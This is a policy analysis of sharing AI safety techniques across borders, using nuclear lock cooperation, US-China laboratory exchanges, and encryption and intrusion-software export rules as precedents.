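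Even a recipient that lacks a technique may not use it, because it distrusts a rival's tools or has other priorities. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives an example from his dealings with China in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). In 2004, a senior Chinese weapons scientist told him that only about 100 of the 20,000 employees at China's weapons academy worked on securing nuclear material and related tasks. The academy was much more interested in working with Americans on basic science.

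A recipient that does use the technique may trust its systems more and so deploy more of them, which could raise the total number of accidents.

The hardest part is comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capability, because the two have no common unit. An official might have to decide whether one fewer serious accident per decade is worth letting a rival build its next model two months sooner. Some officials would reject any trade that helped a rival's armed forces. The comparison is easier for techniques that do little to advance capabilities, such as protecting model weights.

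Being wrong about some of these claims is worse than being wrong about others. If the rival never uses the technique, the sender has mostly wasted its effort, but if the rival becomes more reckless or much more capable, the sender is worse off than if it had refused to share. Even if each of the five claims had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. Sharing might still be worthwhile at those odds if it could prevent a catastrophe.

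### The permissive action link cases

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The administration wanted the Soviet government to learn of the idea and copy it. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, though it's unclear how much the American example influenced this.

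| Country | Date | Who decided | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | The Kennedy administration | The idea of the lock and the reasons for it, without detailed designs |
| China | Early 1980s and 1994 | Energy Department officials, then the State Department | No locks, but later some methods for securing nuclear material |
| Pakistan | After September 2001 | The George W. Bush administration | No locks, but other help with nuclear security |

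Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, toured China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen, and his hosts asked him for help with PALs. He took the request to Washington. According to Hecker, Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, and Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. In 1994 Chinese scientists showed interest in working together on the safety of the weapons themselves, but the State Department limited cooperation to narrower subjects.

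After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration debated sharing PALs with Pakistan but decided that it could not, although the US had earlier helped France and Russia with nuclear security, according to the New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). The newspaper attributed the decision to legal restrictions. It added that Pakistani officials suspected American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch". The administration did spend almost $100 million over six years on a secret programme to help Pakistan secure its weapons, according to a summary of the same report in Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007). Pakistan's reluctance to reveal details of its arsenal may have made this help less effective. Pakistan's Foreign Office called the account "distorted and exaggerated" and said that its red lines had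 always been clear, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007).

Ding, in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), explains the different outcomes by how complex the technology was and how much contact its transfer required. The earliest PALs were little more than combination locks, so a competent engineer could start building one from a description. Later ones were part of the warhead's electronics. Sharing those would have required American experts to work closely with foreign ones and risk revealing something about the warhead. Governments rarely allow this unless the experts already know and trust one another. RAND likewise says a lack of earlier engagement impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, although circumstances tended to favor sharing.

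Hecker's history only partly fits this theory, because American and Chinese scientists had plenty of contact. Agnew's hosts gave him free access to the test site, and a group that included Los Alamos weapons scientists visited it in 1990. The refusals came from officials in Washington. Ding could reply that occasional visits fall far short of the long collaboration that a complex lock would need.

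There are at least three rival explanations:

- The law may have prevented sharing. This works better for Pakistan than for China. The treaty's ban on helping others acquire nuclear weapons protects against new nuclear states, and it counts China, which tested a bomb in 1964, as an existing one. Pakistan first tested in 1998 and does not have that status.
- Washington may help when it fears that a government is losing control of its weapons. It worked closely with Russian laboratories after the Soviet collapse, while Hecker looked for similar turmoil in China's nuclear complex and didn't find it. But fear about Pakistan after 2001 produced money and no locks.
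- The recipient's suspicion may have been enough to stop a transfer. A country that expects a kill switch won't install a foreign lock, whatever the sender decides.

Three countries are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Ding's theory fits the Soviet case best, where a simple idea reached an enemy despite very little trust. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a laboratory can share a method like DPO in a paper, but that sharing one that depends on tacit knowledge requires working relationships that take years to build.

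A refusal may also just send the recipient to another supplier. In 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

### The US-China laboratory exchanges

The exchanges of the 1990s were meant to build such relationships. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to put scientists from its three nuclear weapons laboratories in touch with their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) describes the resulting program from the perspective of a project manager at Sandia, one of the three laboratories. The scientists met unofficially, but officials from six US government bodies oversaw their work. Each side covered its own expenses, and the United States sent China no money.

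A series of workshops began in 1996, and joint projects followed in 1997. They covered:

- the protection and accounting of nuclear material;
- ways of verifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests, including models of how particles travel through the atmosphere;
- the control of nuclear exports.

The main project was a week-long demonstration near Beijing, in June 1998, of how to guard and account for nuclear material in a storage room. The Chinese provided the room, the material and instruments to measure it. The Americans provided sensors, software and a computer that controlled entry and alarms, and neither side had to show the other a warhead.

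Even so, some proposals risked revealing national secrets. The Americans suggested that both countries record the tremors from mining, so that analysts could tell them apart from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data would help others work out how powerful past explosions had been. An AI developer might similarly refuse a joint evaluation if the results would reveal what its models can do.

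The exchanges ended because of an espionage scandal. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced US warhead. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox investigated and reported in January 1999 that China had stolen US weapons designs. After the press picked up the story, US agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) also dates the cancellation to the aftermath of the committee's allegations.

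The 1990s programme can't have been the source of the W-88 information, since the informant came forward before its first workshop. This doesn't rule out earlier visits. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in 1999 that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons development, but it also urged the government to consider what scientific contacts could contribute to safety. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), from the Livermore weapons laboratory, rejects the suggestion that the contacts were uncontrolled and describes "elaborate controls" from the start. Livermore took part in the exchange, and Hecker had proposed it, so neither is neutral. Hecker points out that nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

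Both governments later tried to restart the programme. A Chinese general insisted that Washington first state in writing that the old cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the US nuclear weapons agency got officials to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the attempt failed. The laboratories did resume work with China's civilian nuclear institute. They also helped secure radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre in 2016. Official cooperation has since broken down again, according to NTI, a US non-profit, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

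It's difficult to say how much safer this cooperation made the United States. Hecker believes it greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but says he isn't sure how much the military sites adopted. The Americans got a rare look at China's weapons establishment, but lost it when the exchanges stopped. China kept up scientific cooperation with Russia's weapons institutes, on subjects closer to weapons than those Washington had allowed.

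Hecker's account also contains an unintended argument against sharing. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular weapons secrets than about how Americans organised research, and that knowledge of how to organise research lasts much longer. If so, the close contact that Ding considers necessary for a complex transfer may also expose the knowledge most useful to a rival.

### Better brakes and faster driving

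US policymakers also worried that giving Pakistan PALs would raise the overall risk, because its leaders, with more control over launches, would keep their weapons at a higher state of readiness. RAND compares this to better seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage faster driving. Similarly, China might put a more reliable AI model into military systems or power grids that it would not have trusted to an older one.

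Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival runs 10 AI systems in sensitive jobs, and each has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The expected number of accidents is 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 a year. If a shared technique halves each system's chance to 1%, the expected number falls to 0.10 a year.

| Systems the rival runs after getting the technique | Expected accidents a year |
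|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.25 |

The break-even point is 20 systems. If the rival expands to 25, it has more accidents than before, even though each system is twice as safe. A better technique that cut the rate to 0.5% would raise the break-even point to 40.

The average harm per accident can also change. If the rival expands to just 15 systems, expected accidents fall to 0.15. But if the new systems do more critical work and the average accident becomes 50% more harmful, the expected harm equals that of 0.225 of the old accidents, which is worse than at the start.

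These comparisons all assume that the rival would have stayed at 10 systems without help, but commercial or military competition might have pushed it to 25 anyway. In that case, sharing the technique would halve the rival's expected accidents, from 0.50 a year to 0.25. An official therefore needs to know how many of the extra systems the rival would run only because it had the technique, which is harder to find out than how many it runs in total.

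Nobody knows how strong this effect would be for AI. The fear about Pakistan went untested because the United States never shared the locks. Road safety provides more evidence. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that compulsory safety features in cars had led people to drive more dangerously and had saved no lives overall, but later researchers have mostly found a smaller effect. The objection is probably strongest where poor reliability is the main obstacle to deployment, as it may be for autonomous weapons. It is weaker for a chatbot that millions of people already use.

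### From nuclear locks to AI models

The nuclear cases resemble AI in some important ways. In both, an accident can harm people in other countries, a recipient may suspect a hidden trap in a rival's gift, and a safety technique can serve bad purposes. A PAL prevents unauthorised use of a weapon but does not stop a leader who has the code. Similarly, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully will help whoever gives them.

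The main difference is that a PAL locks a warhead without making it more powerful, while many alignment methods, including RLHF, make a model more useful as well as safer. A country that shares such a method may therefore strengthen its rival even if the rival uses it exactly as intended.

Some nuclear safety measures are part of the warhead's design, which makes them harder to separate from the weapon than a lock. Hecker's group concluded in 1994 that Chinese warheads apparently lacked two such features found in American ones: explosives that are hard to set off by accident, and designs that prevent a significant nuclear yield if the explosive goes off at a single point. China said it had demonstrated the safer explosives in a test in July 1996, during a series that also helped it develop smaller and lighter warheads. If an American expert had helped with the safety features, they might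 also have helped China develop those warheads.

The PAL precedent supports sharing output classifiers and weight protection more than it supports sharing training methods because, like a lock on a weapon, they add little capability. But weight protection mainly prevents theft, so its value to the sender depends on whether the sender is more worried about criminals stealing a Chinese model or about the Chinese government using it.

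The Kennedy administration had to influence one government that controlled every Soviet warhead, but China has many AI developers, and a method given to a state institute may reach none of them or all of them. Developers also have to reapply most safety methods to each new model, whereas a lock stays on the weapon. A sender that wants lasting benefits would therefore need to stay in contact with the recipient, which gives the recipient more chances to learn things the sender didn't mean to share.

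The institute abroad uses the cyber test to evaluate models and doesn't deploy any itself, but companies may release more models if they can cite its approval. Whether that raises the risk depends on how often the test stops a dangerous model and how many additional releases the approval encourages.

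## How encryption and intrusion software are approved for export

If officials decide that a foreign party may have a technique, they still need a procedure for approving the transfer. The United States has had one for encryption for decades and one for tools that help people break into computers since 2021. Both cover security techniques that attackers and defenders can use, so they are natural models for AI safety techniques.

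### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the work on advanced encryption. When universities and companies began to develop their own, the State Department controlled its export under the same rules as weapons. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) quotes the US Munitions List of the time, which included "cryptographic devices" and the technical data related to them. Anyone who wilfully exported either without a licence faced up to two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

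The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), open research could harm that work by leading foreign governments to adopt codes the NSA couldn't break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn something that helped them read American messages. But too much secrecy was also dangerous, because American businesses needed good encryption to stop foreign agents from tampering with their data.

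Officials had a simple measure of encryption strength, the length of the key. In the mid-1990s, most products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the Munitions List, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try.

### Voluntary review of research papers

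In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to an engineering society to warn that papers at its coming symposium might break the arms export law. His letter gave only his home address. The NSA's director denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

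The threat had a weak legal basis. Pierce cites a nonbinding memorandum of May 1978 in which the Justice Department found the arms rules unconstitutional where they restrained private-sector scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas.

In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a study group to look for a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would return it promptly with any requests for changes and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could ignore the requests or appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the head of the NSA and three by the President's science adviser.

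By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended, but Pierce calls the review system a failure, quoting a book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the system was still running, that the NSA had asked for few changes, and that it seemed to have had no lasting chilling effect on research.

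Pierce seems to have been too pessimistic. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. But nobody seems to have counted the papers that authors chose not to send, which matter most. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and it disliked reviewing papers already submitted to a journal.

Wallerstein doubted that the system would suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and the reviewing agency was expert in the subject. AI safety research has far more authors and papers, and the government has no AI agency with comparable experience. However, the share of papers that would worry a reviewer may also be small.

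### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export his paper, source code and instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and the department then dropped its claim that the paper needed a licence.

Bernstein won two rulings in 1996, which the U.S. District Court (1997) later summarised. The court first held that source code was speech for the purposes of the First Amendment. It then held that the arms licensing rules for encryption software were an unlawful prior restraint, which is a government ban on speech before it happens. US courts rarely allow such bans.

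In 1996, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The Clinton White House (1996) explained in a memorandum of 15 November that people increasingly used encryption for legitimate privacy and that the market mattered to the US economy. However, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, the executive order of the same day (Clinton, 1996), gave the Justice Department a vote on licences and said that exports could do harm even if comparable products were available abroad. It allowed the Commerce Secretary to consider foreign products but didn't require it. Clinton also tried to avoid the speech problem by declaring in the order that software must be controlled for what it does and not for any information it conveys. The Commerce Department made the transfer through a rule published on 30 December (Federal Register, 1996).

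The same judge ruled against the new regulations in August 1997, and on 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. A licensing scheme for speech therefore needed a short, fixed time limit and prompt court review, and the government had to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules met none of these conditions. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant couldn't go to court.

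Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. In dissent, Judge Nelson argued that most people who receive encryption code want to use it rather than read it, so exporting it is conduct, not speech.

The court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption before the rehearing. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, says that the court sent the case back on 11 April 2000 and that Bernstein eventually lost because he no longer had standing to sue. Brausch dates that ruling to 8 July 2003, but McCullagh (2003) reported for CNET that the judge dismissed the case on 15 October. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, says that a government lawyer had told the court a year earlier that the government would not enforce several parts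 of the rules.

The case therefore left no binding appellate ruling. But in April 2000 another appeals court held, in a suit by law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code. Hoefer writes that the policy debates following the encryption suits established that governments can control intangible code. That describes later practice fairly well, but the courts never decided how far a licensing scheme for published code could go.

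Fletcher's reasoning would protect some AI techniques better than others. Researchers read training code and papers on jailbreaks much as cryptographers read Snuffle, so a rule requiring a licence to publish them would probably face the same objections. People don't read the weights of an output classifier this way, so a court would have less reason to call them speech.

### The current procedure for encryption

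Most encryption now leaves the United States under License Exception ENC. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out the terms, which depend on the product and the recipient. Recipients in a list of mostly allied countries, called "favoured countries" in the table, get the best terms.

| Item | What the exporter must do | Who can receive it under ENC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products, such as a messaging app | Classify the product itself, export at once and report it once a year | Almost anyone |
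| Encryption chips, many code libraries, unusual encryption methods, forensic tools | Send BIS a classification request and wait 30 days | Almost anyone |
| Large network equipment, unpublished source code, customised products, tools for penetrating networks | Send a request, wait 30 days and report sales twice a year | Outside the favoured countries, mainly recipients that are not governments |

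A company with a product in either of the last two rows goes through these steps:

1. It answers a technical questionnaire about the product's encryption and submits it to BIS electronically. A coordinator at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, also reviews the request.
2. It can usually start exporting to the favoured countries as soon as it has submitted the request.
3. It waits 30 days before exporting elsewhere. If BIS has not objected by then, the company may go ahead.
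4. It answers any further questions within 14 days, or 28 with an extension. BIS can put a request on hold, and the days on hold don't count towards the 30.
5. It reports sales for the first half of the year by 1 August and for the second half by 1 February, if the product requires it. The report names the buyers and gives the quantities, but leaves out free and anonymous downloads.

The company must submit a new request if it changes how the encryption works, but not for ordinary patches and upgrades. For products it may classify itself, it sends BIS an annual list, due 1 February, of those it made available in the previous year.

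The rules for published source code are much lighter. Since a rule change in March 2021, a developer can post code that uses standard encryption methods without notifying anyone. If the code uses a non-standard method, the developer has to email BIS and the NSA a copy of the code or its web address. The code is then outside the EAR.

Some exports still need a licence. According to BIS's *When a license is required*, exporters need one to sell unpublished source code or penetration tools to any government body outside the favoured countries, but for network equipment they need one only for sales to the more sensitive bodies. Products that let customers plug in their own encryption need a licence for every recipient outside those countries. The licence exception also doesn't cover destinations under the strictest US restrictions, or code-breaking and penetration tools that the exporter has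 reason to know will be used on a system without its owner's permission.

Under ENC, an American company can sell a finished encryption product to a private company in China, but it generally needs a licence to explain how to build one. It can still share encryption technology with its own foreign employees for internal work without any review, unless they are nationals of the most restricted countries.

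### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 exporting countries, including Russia but not China, that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the group added entries on intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences.

The entries covered systems and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing it. They did not cover the intrusion software itself, as Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* notes. This exclusion was meant to keep the controls from applying to victims, since anyone with an infected computer has a copy of the software.

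BIS proposed US rules on intrusion software in May 2015, and security researchers objected strongly. Researchers often test whether a flaw is dangerous by writing a small program, called an exploit, that uses it to break in. Suppose a researcher in Texas writes one for a flaw in a German company's browser. The exploit was not a controlled item, but an explanation of how it gets past the browser's defences could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The proposal required a licence to export such technology to any country except Canada, so the researcher might have had to wait for permission before telling the company how to fix the flaw.

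Companies that test their clients' security had a similar problem, because their tools do much the same things as an attacker's. International companies worried that the rule could cover their internal bug reports and chat messages. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Google opposed the rule, but its forecast shows how broadly the wording could apply.

US officials returned to the Wassenaar negotiations because of objections from companies, academics and members of Congress, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*. In 2017 the group agreed on three changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists in its later rule. The entry on tools now refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, a phrase that describes attackers' tools more closely. The entry on technology no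 longer covers exchanges made to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. Products limited to basic software updates are exempt.

### The exception for cybersecurity items

BIS adopted the new wording in October 2021 and, after public comments, revised its rule in May 2022 in *Information Security Controls* (2022). The rule created License Exception ACE, for "authorized cybersecurity exports". ACE requires no classification request, waiting period or sales report, so exporters decide for themselves whether they qualify.

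HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) quotes the definition of vulnerability disclosure, which covers finding, reporting or analysing a vulnerability with those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information with the people dealing with an incident.

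The rule protects these activities in two ways. Technology exchanged for either purpose is not controlled under the intrusion-software entry at all. Tools remain on the control list, but ACE allows many exports of them. The terms in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, current to August 2026, lead to these results for a US exporter:

| Recipient and purpose | Tool for delivering intrusion software | Technology for developing intrusion software |
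|---|---|---|
| Company or government body in most allied countries | ACE applies | ACE applies |
| Private company in China, to fix a flaw | ACE applies | Not controlled |
| Private company in China, for another purpose | Licence, unless it is a bank, insurer, medical institution or US subsidiary | Licence, with the same exceptions |
| Chinese government body, to fix a flaw | Licence | Not controlled |
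| Chinese government body, for another purpose | Licence | Licence |

ACE never applies if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without permission. The rule defines "government" broadly to include government-run research institutes, anyone acting on a government's behalf, and telecommunications companies in which a government holds at least 25% of the votes.

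Many tools for testing networks also contain encryption, which can make them confusing to classify. The first question in BIS's *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) Flowchart* is whether the encryption entries describe the item. If they do, ACE is the wrong exception. BIS's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) also describe an exporter who wants to send a tool to a Chinese company to improve the company's general security. The definition of vulnerability disclosure suggests that this doesn't qualify, since there is no particular flaw to resolve.

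### What the controls cost and what they delayed

No study gives a reliable figure for what encryption controls cost the United States. In *Export Controls*, the Congressional Research Service put the yearly loss from all US export controls at between $500 million and $14 billion, and encryption accounted for only part of that. The Service also warns against using lost sales as a measure. A company that loses a foreign order can usually use its staff and equipment to produce something else, so the economy loses only part of the order's value.

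Export controls on encryption must have cost little at first, because the market was tiny. Pierce cites official figures that put US exports of cryptographic devices at $800,000 in 1978 and $1.8 million in 1979. By the late 1990s encryption was part of web browsers and ordinary business software, so controlling it could hold up the sale of a much more valuable product.

Foreign developers did fill much of the gap. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, of which at least 167 used strong methods. The count is good evidence that buyers had alternatives, but it doesn't measure sales or quality. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposed the controls, argued that the controls were futile because anyone abroad could download strong encryption for free. It also quoted a Commerce Department finding that American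 products were better on the whole. At a 1999 hearing, U.S. senators discussed a bill to free exports wherever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. The bill did not pass, but the Commerce Department relaxed its rules the next year.

The controls also made some products less secure. To sell abroad, companies shipped versions with short encryption keys, and software still supported these weak settings years after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers and websites to use them. One of these attacks, Logjam, initially affected an estimated 8.4% of the million most popular web domains, including American ones. A laboratory that sent a deliberately weakened safeguard abroad could have a similar problem if its own suppliers later adopted it.

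For researchers, the main burden was delay and uncertainty. Bernstein spent three years arguing with officials before he sued and another eight in court, over source code that filled fewer than four printed pages. Fletcher cited evidence that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming later licence applications. Nobody knows how common this was, because withheld work leaves few traces.

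The benefits of the encryption controls are even less certain. They probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in mass-market products, which would have helped the NSA read foreign messages for longer, but the evidence is classified. There are no good measurements of the intrusion-software rule's effects either. The 2015 proposal never took effect, so estimates of its costs are only predictions, and exporters who rely on ACE don't file reports that researchers could count.

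### An encryption-style request for an AI safeguard

If BIS listed output classifiers and let laboratories export them on the same terms as network equipment, a laboratory that wanted to sell one abroad would first fill in a questionnaire about what the classifier blocks, how the laboratory trained it and how often it makes mistakes. If BIS did not respond within 30 days, the laboratory could send the classifier to private customers in most countries, and it would report the sales twice a year.

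Some of this would work well. The laboratory would have a firm date to plan around, which no AI developer had in June 2026. Its foreign staff could keep working on the classifier if BIS copied the rule on employees. Distinguishing the product from the technology would also help, because a Chinese company could get the finished classifier without the sensitive training examples.

The 30-day limit would be a problem, though, because a laboratory may retrain a classifier whenever somebody finds a way around it, whereas encryption methods stay the same for years. If the laboratory retrains every two weeks, it will be using the third version by the time BIS clears the first. The exemption for patches wouldn't obviously help, because retraining changes the behaviour that BIS reviewed. In June, Anthropic had a new classifier ready and Fable 5 back on sale within 19 days of the first letter, so a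 30-day review of the new classifier would have delayed the model's return.

Reviewers would also lack a measure like key length. A classifier that blocks 99% of one set of attacks may block far fewer of another, and reviewers would have to decide what result was too good, or too revealing, to export. The NSA could judge encryption because it tried to break it every day. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, has examined Anthropic's safeguards, so it might be able to do the technical evaluation. But Hoefer points out that there is no published standard for which of its findings should lead to which restrictions.

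The procedure would probably also be hardest on the recipients most likely to ask for safety techniques. ENC is stricter with foreign governments than with companies because governments are the targets of US intelligence. For AI, the request may come from a government-backed safety institute. Outside the favoured countries, the institute would need a licence to buy a classifier that a private company in the same country could buy without one.

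A classification request also requires a product to send. If the classifier runs on the laboratory's own servers and foreign customers see only its effects, there is no file to classify, and it remains unsettled whether access is an export.

### An intrusion-style exception for test results

Results about a model's weaknesses seem to fit ACE better. They are probably EAR99 in most cases, so an exception would matter only if BIS first decided to control them. If it did, and copied the protection for vulnerability disclosure, an American laboratory that found a jailbreak in a Chinese company's model could send the company the prompts and an explanation at once. Without such an exception, the control would repeat the mistake of 2015 and delay fixing a model that people were already using.

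The exception would depend on the recipient being able to fix a flaw. When the maker of ordinary software issues a patch, the flaw gradually disappears, but many jailbreaks have no complete fix. If the company has published the model's weights, every downloaded copy keeps the weakness. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, including the sender's, so a report that helps one developer could give it a way to attack the others' models. Some test results describe a dangerous capability rather than a flaw, such as being able to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. The useful response may then be to withdraw the model, and it is unclear whether that counts as "resolving" a vulnerability.

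The foreign institute that asked for the cyber test would have trouble qualifying, because it wants to examine many models and the definition protects only exchanges with those who carry out or coordinate repairs. If its government made it responsible for coordinating repairs, it could receive explanations of particular weaknesses. But it would still count as a government body, so under terms like those of ACE, an institute in China would need a licence for any attack tools in the package, even if it wanted them only to confirm a repair. An allied institute could usually receive both the tools and the explanations.

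The rule's distinction between companies and governments is also less clear in practice. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their network products to a government ministry within two days. Officials may not count a jailbreak as such a vulnerability. If they do, a report that an American laboratory can legally send to a Chinese company would reach the Chinese government before the company had time to fix the model.

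## How military, nuclear and biological information is cleared for release

Governments have separate release procedures for military secrets, nuclear technology and research on dangerous pathogens, because they own much of this information or fear that a single release could help someone kill many people. The procedures for encryption and intrusion software deal mostly with products that private companies sell. An AI technique could fall under one of the military, nuclear or biological procedures, for example if a government weapons laboratory wrote part of a CBRN evaluation. Officials could also use these procedures as models when designing rules for techniques that no current procedure covers.

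### The National Disclosure Policy

US officials follow the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1) when they decide whether a foreign government may see classified military information. The policy contains criteria, limits, definitions and release arrangements for every US department that shares such information, according to *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information* from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs US arms sales to other governments. The Secretary of Defense issues the policy with the agreement of the Secretaries of State and Energy and the head of central intelligence, according to a security handbook on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website.

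Most decisions don't go to a committee. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5230.11*, an official with delegated authority can approve a disclosure that serves a lawful US government purpose. The official must represent the part of the department that originated the information, and its classification must not exceed the level that the policy allows the official to release. These levels vary with the country and the type of information. The disclosure must also meet criteria that amount to five tests:

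- It fits US foreign policy and security aims towards the recipient.
- It does not put the US position in military technology at unreasonable risk, even if the information later leaks.
- The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
- The United States gets a benefit at least equal to the value of what it discloses.
- The disclosure goes no further than its purpose requires.

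For the third test, US officials study intelligence on the recipient, inspect its security on site and negotiate general security agreements. This test would probably rule out China, whatever the results of the other four. The fourth test would be awkward to apply to a safety technique, even if the recipient were an ally, because an official would have to put a value on fewer accidents in another country.

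Only the Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary have original authority to make exceptions, and the Secretary has delegated that authority to the National Disclosure Policy Committee. Its members come from the State Department, the intelligence agencies, the military departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The National Security Council receives a report on the exceptions each year.

The policy applies only to classified military information. A separate law covers nuclear weapons design data, and the policy does not cover a test that a private laboratory wrote without classified material. It would cover the cyber test if, for instance, military hackers had contributed classified tasks.

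### One request from start to decision

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes how the procedure works for arms sales in *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026). Suppose an allied government wants to buy a fighter aircraft with stealth features, night-vision equipment and an encrypted radio.

1. The ally sends a letter of request, or raises the matter informally with US officers at the embassy in its capital.
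2. The military department that owns the technology, here the Air Force, appoints a specialist to manage the request. This is often a foreign disclosure officer.
3. The officer checks whether the request is complete and whether the United States has already agreed to share the same or similar technology with this ally. The search can take a few days or as long as a year.
4. If a policy or precedent covers the request, the officer sends it to DSCA for final approval.
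5. If nothing covers it, the Air Force can refuse, adopt a new policy or, where it lacks the authority to do so, ask for specialised reviews.
6. Each specialised group examines its own part of the aircraft. If all of them agree, the request goes to DSCA. If any one of them objects, the answer is no.

The aircraft in this example would need at least three specialised reviews. One group covers stealth and ways of defeating it, another covers night vision, and the National Security Agency leads the review of communications security, which covers the radio. Other groups handle satellite navigation and missile technology. The stealth group also reviews anti-tamper protection, such as encryption and hardware barriers that stop a recipient from taking a system apart to copy it. A separate committee reviewed anti-tamper protection until the department merged some of these groups.

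A refusal often starts a negotiation. If only the communications reviewers object, officials may look for a different radio that those reviewers will accept. Reviewers could treat a classified version of the cyber test the same way. If one task relied on a software flaw that only US intelligence knew about, they could remove that task and release the others.

### What auditors found about delay

Roughly 7,000 arms sales cases a year go through this procedure. One official told GAO that more than 70% continue existing sales, such as updates to equipment the ally already has, so the officer can approve them under existing policy. If that is right, fewer than about 2,100 cases a year need further review. Officials also estimated that delays in the search for a precedent affect less than 10% of requests.

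The department produced these estimates itself, and GAO did not independently validate them. The department was still developing common performance measures, including average review time, so it is unclear how long a typical case takes. The disclosure committee has 10 days to consider an exception. The National Security Agency aims for 10 days but has no fixed limit, and other groups may not have one either.

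The cases that do get stuck tend to involve new technology or a high-profile country. GAO found several reasons:

- No single office has authority over all the reviewers. Officials called the arrangement "hydra-headed".
- Each military department has its own database, and a disclosure officer may lack the clearance to learn why somebody else's committee is holding up a request.
- Six of the 10 organisations that the department surveyed had missed review deadlines, and they blamed some of the delays on a lack of staff. The Navy alone was short of an estimated 126 full-time employees.
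- Some officers move to another post after between six months and three years, often just as they become good at the job.

In 2003, GAO's *Defense Trade* recommended giving committee members complete information in a central database. In 2026, the department was still exploring a common system.

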